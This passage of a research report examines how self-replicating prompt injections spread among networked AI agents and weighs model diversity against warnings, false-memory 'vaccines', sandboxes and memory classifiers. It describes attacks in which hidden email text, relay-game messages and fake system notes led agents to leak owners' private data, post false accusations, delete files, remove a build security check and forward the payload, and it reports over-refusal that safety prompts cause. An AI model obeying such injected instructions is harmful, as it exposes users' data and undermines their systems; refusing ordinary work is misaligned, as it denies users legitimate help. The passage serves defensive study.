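Agents' limited attention makes it even harder for a payload to spread. The average number of readers per post equals the number of posts an agent reads for each one it writes. If agents read 20 posts for every one they write, and each infected agent writes one infected post, the payload must infect more than 5% of its readers for the number of infected agents to grow. An attacker can reach more agents by posting more, as the seven accounts did, but that extra exposure comes from the attacker rather than from infected agents.

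The payloads may also have been weak. The m/askmoltys text openly asked agents to copy it, and open requests of this kind led Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to refuse payloads in the experiments. Attackers had little reason to write better ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any Moltbook post can reach any agent, so flooding the site is easier than building a worm. But weak payloads can't be the whole explanation, because optimised ones also failed on the local copy.

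The analysis could also have missed some spread. The archive contains only public posts, so an agent that stored a payload but never posted it would leave no trace. The Crustafarian posts asked agents to recruit on Discord, Slack and other services outside the archive. The keyword search targeted explicit requests to copy or obey, so it could have missed subtler payloads. Papadopoulos and colleagues call their analysis a light study. Its results make a large outbreak of openly self-replicating posts unlikely, but they provide little evidence about private messages or hidden influence.

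Whatever stopped these payloads, colouring would not work on a site like Moltbook, because any agent can read any post and the site's operator doesn't choose the agents' models.

### A worm on Microsoft's internal platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) provides the best evidence of prompt injections spreading over several hops outside a purpose-built simulation. The researchers attacked a live internal platform, isolated from outside systems, where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and by the time of the tests they had weeks of conversation history.

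In one attack, a researcher sent a single message, presented as a relay game, to one agent. The message instructed the agent to send back its owner's private wallet data, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group received the message, disclosed data and passed it on. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the agents' owners.

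Since the payload instructed each agent to write to only one other, the reproduction number R could not exceed 1 and the outbreak could only grow one agent at a time. A version that instructed each agent to write to five others might have spread much faster, as every agent in the group obeyed. The message continued to circulate after it had reached every agent, so receiving it once did not make an agent immune.

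The platform's agents ran on several OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5) and had different instructions and memories. Microsoft Research does not state which models the six agents used. If the researchers chose the agents at random, the payload very probably crossed between models. Even if 80% of the platform's agents ran on one model, the chance that six random agents all used it would be only about a quarter. But the researchers may have set up the test group with a single model. Since all the models came from one developer, the test provides little evidence about whether payloads can cross between models from different developers.

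Other attacks on the platform spread influence without asking agents to copy a text. The researchers persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another, and prompted a few more to support it. The thread drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. If every infected agent's post on a popular forum had 42 readers, diversity would have to keep the average chance of infection below 2.4% to keep R under 1. However, few posts get so much attention, and the attackers helped this one get it.

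In another test, the attacker asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" for a second agent and report back. The first agent turned this short request into a friendly questionnaire, and the second answered with its owner's medical schedule and other private details. Using a different model for the second agent might not have helped, because the questionnaire contained none of the attacker's wording and looked like an ordinary message from a colleague.

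A few agents became more cautious without specific instructions. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect private data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports that this behaviour limited how far attacks spread, but gives no figures for the effect.

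These agents helped by changing how agents elsewhere responded, through the same forum that had spread the false accusation, whereas the resistant agents in a colouring help by blocking paths between other agents. Similarly, when Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents about self-replicating messages, some of those agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the payload. Microsoft Research thinks the caution arose from both the model and the agent's accumulated history. An operator therefore could not have produced it reliably by choosing models, but could copy a useful warning into every agent's prompt.

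### Self-replicating injections in OpenAI's training

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". OpenAI discovered these injections through GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and the company uses these attacks in training to make its models more resistant.

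According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report that quotes the post at length, OpenAI deliberately gave the attacking model the extra goal of making the target repeat the injection in a public output, such as an email. The researchers found working self-copying injections in June 2026 while training GPT-5.6.

In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to reply to an email and arrange a training session. Hidden text in the email told the assistant to answer in Spanish and to quote the whole email at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complied, so its reply carried the same instructions. Neither request looks harmful, so a model trained to refuse harmful goals would be unlikely to refuse them. Many email programs also quote earlier messages automatically, in which case even an assistant that ignored the injection would pass it on.

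Other examples did more damage. A fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. A fake version of the note a harness writes when it shortens a long conversation led an agent to remove a security check from a build script. In a task on Slack, a workplace messaging service, a series of messages gradually drew the agent away from its work until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

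Cross notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. The results also don't show whether the payloads would transfer between models. In the email and file attacks, the attacker and the target were both based on GPT-5.4-mini, and in the Slack task both used GPT-5.5.

OpenAI now includes self-replicating attacks in the training of new models and expects those models to resist such attacks better. If OpenAI is right, an operator would do better to move every agent to a newer model than to keep older ones for variety.

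### How much deployed agents differ

There appears to be no public census of the models that deployed agents run. The networks that researchers have described vary in their mix of models. Microsoft's platform used several generations of one developer's models. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a live laboratory for *Agents of Chaos*. According to Aktagon's summary of that study, also titled *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the six agents ran on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5. All six used the OpenClaw harness, so they handled messages and saved files the same way despite the difference in models.

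*AgentWorm* describes weaknesses that OpenClaw agents share whichever model they run. The harness loads configuration files without checking who changed them, and by default it carries out the model's commands without separate approval. The public marketplace scans new skills for malware but does not require anyone to review the code.

System prompts may be nearly as uniform. Papadopoulos and colleagues think that the vast majority of autonomous agents run with something close to OpenClaw's default personality file, although they did not count. This uniformity may do some good. Two harmful payloads that had spread in the coding teams failed to infect even the first agent exposed to them in the paired encounters. The researchers attribute this to the default file, which includes guidance on being careful with users' data.

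Permissions seem to vary least in the settings that could stop an infection from spreading. OpenClaw includes an optional sandbox, which isolates an agent's commands and files from the rest of the computer, and it stopped the *AgentWorm* attack completely in tests. The researchers also surveyed public OpenClaw configurations and found that none of the deployments they observed had enabled the controls that could break the infection cycle. Public configurations may be unrepresentative, since careful owners may be less willing to publish theirs. But the controls need explicit setup, and many owners probably keep the defaults.

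Agents' memories diverge without planning. Microsoft's agents developed different habits over weeks of conversation, and a few became cautious enough to influence the rest. An operator can't rely on this divergence as a defence, because the same process could make other agents more trusting.

Deployed agents therefore seem to differ most in their models and memories, and least in their harnesses and permissions. If so, anyone who judges a network's protection by how many different models it uses will overestimate that protection.

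Sub-agents can make a network more uniform than its operator intends. An agent may start several temporary agents to share its work, and harnesses differ in how much of the parent's context they pass on. If a sub-agent receives all of an infected parent's context, or loads the same workspace files, it starts with the payload already in its prompt. The parent doesn't need to copy the payload into a message, a step at which errors often stop an injection. If the payload infects each sub-agent with probability 0.8, an infected parent that starts four sub-agents creates 3.2 new infections on average.

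Running sub-agents on a different model would help only if that model resists a payload whose position may make it look like a legitimate instruction. Giving sub-agents only the task and the necessary files would remove some of the risk, but an infected parent could still write the payload into the task description. Most sub-agents stop running when they finish their task, so an infected one does lasting harm mainly through the files it changes, the messages it sends and the results it returns to its parent.

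## What diversity costs, compared with other defences

An operator that mixes models usually has to include some it wouldn't otherwise have chosen. These may cost more to run, do some jobs less well, or be more vulnerable to injections. Each extra model also adds another supplier that handles the operator's data and another set of updates to follow. Warnings, restrictions and filters avoid most of these drawbacks because they work with a single model.

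### Ten assistants on one model or three

In the search for payloads in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the charges divided by the number of workflow runs come to about 5 cents per run on GPT-5.6 Luna, 9 cents on Kimi-K2.6, 10 cents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and less than 2 cents on GPT-OSS-120B. Suppose a company's ten assistants complete 1,000 such workflows a month. If all ten use Luna, the company pays about $50. If four use Luna, three use Kimi and three use DeepSeek, and each does an equal share of the work, it pays about $75. These figures are approximate because each average comes from a different series of tests and suppliers change their prices.

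The mixed team costs $25 more than an all-Luna team, and its members are easier to infect on average because Luna was the most resistant of the four models. Replacing DeepSeek with GPT-OSS-120B would bring the cost back down to about $51, but that model was also far easier to infect than Luna.

Diversity also raises the attacker's costs. A payload that works on Luna costs $199, while a set of three payloads, one for each model, costs $321. If the three payloads can spread together, the attacker pays the extra $122 once, while the company pays an extra $25 every month. A company with 100 times as many workflows would pay an extra $2,500 a month, but the attacker would still pay $321.

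The amount of testing needed grows faster than the number of models. *AgentWorm* ran 450 trials per model. Three models form nine ordered pairs of sender and recipient, so running as many trials for every pair would take 4,050. The operator needs those results to know whether the mixture creates a barrier at all, and some of them go out of date whenever a supplier changes a model.

### Safety instructions and "vaccines"

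Defences that use only one model can have drawbacks too, such as making agents refuse legitimate work. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured this problem in a simulated chemistry laboratory. A manager, a robot technician and five specialists ran the laboratory, and all seven agents used the same OpenAI model within each run. The researchers gave the manager a normal research task and, after the agents had processed two messages, sent one of 12 malicious prompts to a randomly chosen specialist. The prompts called for a chemical reaction that would blow up the laboratory. A run counted as safe if no agent ordered the robot to carry out the reaction.

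Because the agents mostly passed the malicious instructions on in their own words, many more versions circulated than the original 12. The experiment therefore tests the spread of instructions in general, not of text that copies itself exactly.

Peigné and colleagues compared four defences. Two were instructions added to the system prompt. The "passive" version told agents to watch for attempts to get around their rules, and the "active" version also told them to warn other agents. The other two were "vaccines", false memories placed at the start of an agent's history. In the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing a dangerous request, and in the active one it also remembered alerting a colleague. The remembered requests, such as flooding the laboratory or sending its microscopes to an unfamiliar address, had nothing to do with explosions.

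A second experiment measured cooperation. The researchers took 30 agents from ordinary runs, each with a history of seven messages, and gave each agent six unusual but harmless instructions. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of 36 runs that were safe, and the second is the share of harmless instructions that the agents followed.

| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
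|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% / 92% | 72% / 80% | 67% / 88% | 94% / 97% | 81% / 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% / 64% | 100% / 29% | 100% / 43% | 94% / 64% | 92% / 63% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 81% / 98% | 94% / 68% | 92% / 74% | 78% / 97% | 97% / 97% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 81% / 92% | 100% / 26% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 92% | 94% / 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% / 92% | 69% / 64% | 81% / 78% | 50% / 91% | 86% / 91% |

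Peigné and colleagues report that, on average, the safety instructions raised the share of safe runs from 77% to 87–88%, but cut cooperation from 87% to 52% with the passive version and 61% with the active one. The vaccines left average cooperation unchanged, which is the active vaccine's clear advantage over the instructions. It also had the best safety record, at 90%, but that lead is small enough to be chance. A likely reason for the difference in cooperation is that a general warning may lead the model to treat any unusual request as suspicious, whereas the vaccine's false memory shows it a specific kind of harm.

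No defence was best for every model. The passive vaccine gave a perfect result on the August version of GPT-4o but didn't help the May version or GPT-4o mini. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both sets of safety instructions coincided with more explosions, though 36 runs are too few to be sure the instructions were the cause. An operator who mixed these models would have to maintain a different defence for each or accept that some agents were poorly protected.

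The two versions of GPT-4o also show why updates require new tests. Without a defence, both were safe in 81% of runs. With the passive instructions, the May version followed 68% of harmless requests, but the August version followed only 26%. An operator with models from three suppliers faces such changes on three different schedules.

Uneven behaviour can make a mixed team worse at its job even when nobody attacks it. Suppose a task passes through five agents, and each must accept one unusual request. If refusals are independent, five agents on the May version of GPT-4o would complete the task 89% of the time. A team with one agent on each of the five models would complete it 49% of the time, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo refuses often. Adding the passive instructions would lower the mixed team's rate to about 3%.

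These figures probably overstate the loss in everyday work, where few requests are so strange. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following strange instructions is only a stand-in for cooperation, and they did not measure whether the agents still finished their research. They also used simple attacks, and all five models are now old.

### A warning about messages that spread

The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested is narrower than the instructions in the laboratory experiment. It describes self-spreading ideas and instructs the agent to refuse any request that asks it both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. The researchers used the first version they generated and did not try to improve it.

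They then tried to develop payloads that would defeat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the payloads could read full transcripts of the failures, which showed that the agents had been warned. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond one hop. Most failed to persuade even the first agent. In rare cases, that agent carried out the action but refused to pass on the instructions. One payload that promoted a cryptocurrency reached the next agent about 5% of the time because it was worded as practical advice about preserving files. Even if it had kept that rate at later hops, an infected agent with five fresh contacts would have infected only 0.25 others on average.

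The warning adds one paragraph to each prompt, so it costs almost nothing to run. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test whether warned agents refused legitimate requests, but such refusals are plausible. Legitimate requests can also ask agents to act and pass the request on, as when a coordinator asks team leaders to adopt a new file format and tell their own teams to do the same. In one transcript, a warned agent apologised in case the message it had rejected was a genuine test of the system. Still, a warning about one pattern should cause fewer false alarms than a general instruction to be suspicious.

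The warning may also miss payloads that don't look like requests to spread something. In OpenAI's email example, the hidden text contained an instruction to quote the whole message in the reply, but none to recruit another agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not make payloads spread without explicit and prominent instructions to do so, and they acknowledge that a stronger jailbreak might make the model ignore the warning. The result is good evidence that this low-overhead defence works on one model against one method of writing payloads, but operators should test it on the models they use.

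### Rules and restrictions in OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* reports weaker results from rules that OpenClaw users already share with each other. It tested three sets, each adding to the one before. The first advised general caution with links, commands and outside messages. The second added that text from web pages, emails and other people is data and never instructions. The third told the agent not to follow instructions in a message, web page or skill to change its own configuration files.

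Across four models, the worm succeeded 65% of the time without extra rules, and 55%, 53% and 37% of the time under three sets of extra rules. The strictest rules worked best against worms delivered through web pages, where the success rate fell from 54% to 25%, but worms delivered through skills still succeeded half the time. If each infected agent contacts five others, a 37% success rate means it infects about 1.85 of them on average (R ≈ 1.85), so an outbreak could still grow.

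Attacks through skills succeeded in 75% of trials under the second set of rules and 65% under the first. *AgentWorm* attributes the difference to the payload already being in a file that the agent trusts, but each rate comes from 60 trials, so the difference could easily be chance. The explanation better fits the results under the strictest rules, where the traces show that the model read the rule and the payload in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and often followed the payload because its steps were more specific.

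It isn't clear why these rules did so much worse than the warning did on Haiku 4.5. The experiments used different models and payloads, and an *AgentWorm* attacker could make three attempts of up to eight turns each. The wording may also matter, because the warning is about replication, which every worm needs, while most of the OpenClaw rules concern commands, links and files. Testing both texts against the same attack would be an easy way to check whether the wording matters.

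OpenClaw also has controls that don't depend on the model's judgement. The researchers tested a limit on the commands an agent may run, and the optional sandbox.

| Control | Stored the payload | Ran the harmful action | Passed the payload on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limit on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The limit on commands stopped all the harmful actions but hardly affected the spread. OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool, so agents could still save the payload and send it to others. If each agent had five contacts, R would still be about 3.5. The limit would barely hinder an attacker who wanted to spread false information, which requires no commands.

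The sandbox worked because it discards changes to the configuration file when the session ends, so the payload is gone when the agent restarts, whichever model it uses. This also prevents the agent from saving useful changes to its configuration, and *AgentWorm* does not measure how much that would affect its work. The test checked for spread only after a restart, so the result of zero applies only to worms that need a saved file. An agent in a sandbox might still forward a payload during the session in which it reads it.

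Some controls take up users' time. One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then chose a weaker setting. Another reported that permanently approving one harmless command had also approved the program that runs all the others. Such problems may help explain why *AgentWorm* found no sandbox in any public configuration. Of 36 configurations that users backed up, 29 controlled who could connect to the agent, but this control doesn't help when a permitted contact sends a payload.

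### Checking what agents store and share

An operator can also inspect text before it enters an agent's memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an off-the-shelf classifier for instructions that appear to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory produced by the main payload template, but also four of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions.

That false-alarm rate of about 17% is uncertain with so few examples, and it applies to memories chosen to be difficult. The rate would probably be lower for most of what an assistant saves. But the perfect detection rate is optimistic, because the researchers developed the template on a harness that didn't screen memories, so their search didn't favour versions that could evade the classifier. Running the same search with the classifier switched on would show how much more effort an attacker would need.

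An operator can also block access to the attacker's web service by allowing only listed websites, or by requiring the user's approval before an assistant uploads a file to a new address. Both add little work if assistants use only a few outside services. Neither measure stops an assistant from copying the payload out of its memory, although those copies lose detail at each hop.

Files need checking as well as memories. In one of the larger simulations, a single document written by an infected assistant caused 22 of the 30 infections over 41 time steps. Clearing the assistants' memories would not have ended that outbreak, because any assistant that read the document again could have been reinfected.

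Screening the most widely read files first would save effort. Across the larger simulations, the most prolific 20% of infected assistants caused 69% of transmissions. Blocking everything those assistants passed on would have cut the early R from 1.66 to about 0.5. This is the best case, because it relies on identifying the main spreaders with hindsight. But the three most prolific were each the most widely read assistant in their run, and an operator can measure the number of readers in advance, so it is a useful guide.

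In 2024, Lee and Tiwari tested a simpler measure, in which the harness labels each agent's output so that the next agent can tell it apart from the user's instructions. The label takes only a few words and needs no change to the model. Neither the label nor the existing defences they tried were enough alone, but combining the label with those defences greatly reduced the spread of injections.

### One well-defended configuration or several

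Operators have limited time and money for security, which is an argument for using a single configuration. With one model and one harness, all the testing goes into one target, and each fix protects every agent. The laboratory experiment supports this. The August version of GPT-4o with the passive vaccine had no explosions in 36 runs and cooperated as much as it did without a defence. Adding GPT-4o mini for variety would have introduced agents on which the vaccine had no effect.

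However, researchers have tested these defences only against payloads they thought of. If all agents share the same configuration, a new payload that gets past the defence in one agent gets past it in all of them. Diversity makes such total failures rarer but small failures more frequent.

How much diversity adds to other defences depends partly on how those defences fail. Suppose a uniform population has an R of 4, and a memory classifier stops 90% of infections. If each infected memory has an independent 10% chance of escaping detection, R falls to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out, so diversity adds little. If the classifier instead always catches nine of every ten payloads and always misses the tenth, the tenth still spreads with an R of 4. Adding models that resist that payload could then contain the outbreak.

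In the same example, the operator could keep the best model everywhere and still add variety by using two different classifiers or giving neighbouring agents different vaccines. A payload that evaded one defence would then have to evade the other to keep spreading. The defences might share blind spots, though, as models do. Peigné and colleagues gave every agent in a run the same type of defence, so their results don't show whether mixing defences would help.

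Diversity can also bring R below 1 when another defence reduces it but not by enough. *AgentWorm*'s strictest rules left R at about 1.85 with five contacts. If the operator also divided the agents at random between two configurations, and payloads never crossed between them, R would fall to about 0.93. Using two configurations without the rules would leave R at about 1.6. With both measures, R would rise above 1 again if the crossing probability exceeded 3%. Alternating the two configurations instead of assigning them at random would keep R below 1 up to a crossing probability of about 11%, for a fixed payload written for one of them.

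Limits on commands also work well with diversity, because they reduce the damage an infected agent can do but not the spread. Diversity adds less when agents run in a sandbox. A working sandbox already stops a worm that must survive in a saved file from infecting any agent, so a second model would only be a backup in case the sandbox failed or someone switched it off. Varying the model adds nothing when the weakness is in a component that all the agents share, such as a memory classifier that misses the payload or a harness that copies it without calling the model.

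Diversity adds less cost if the operator already uses several models for other reasons. A company may want different models and prompts so that its agents don't all agree on the same wrong answer, or may use a cheap model for routine tasks and an expensive one for difficult tasks. It has already paid most of the costs, and choosing which agents get which model adds little. A company that otherwise needs only one model has to pay all the costs, including those of a second supplier and extra tests, before it gets any protection from diversity.
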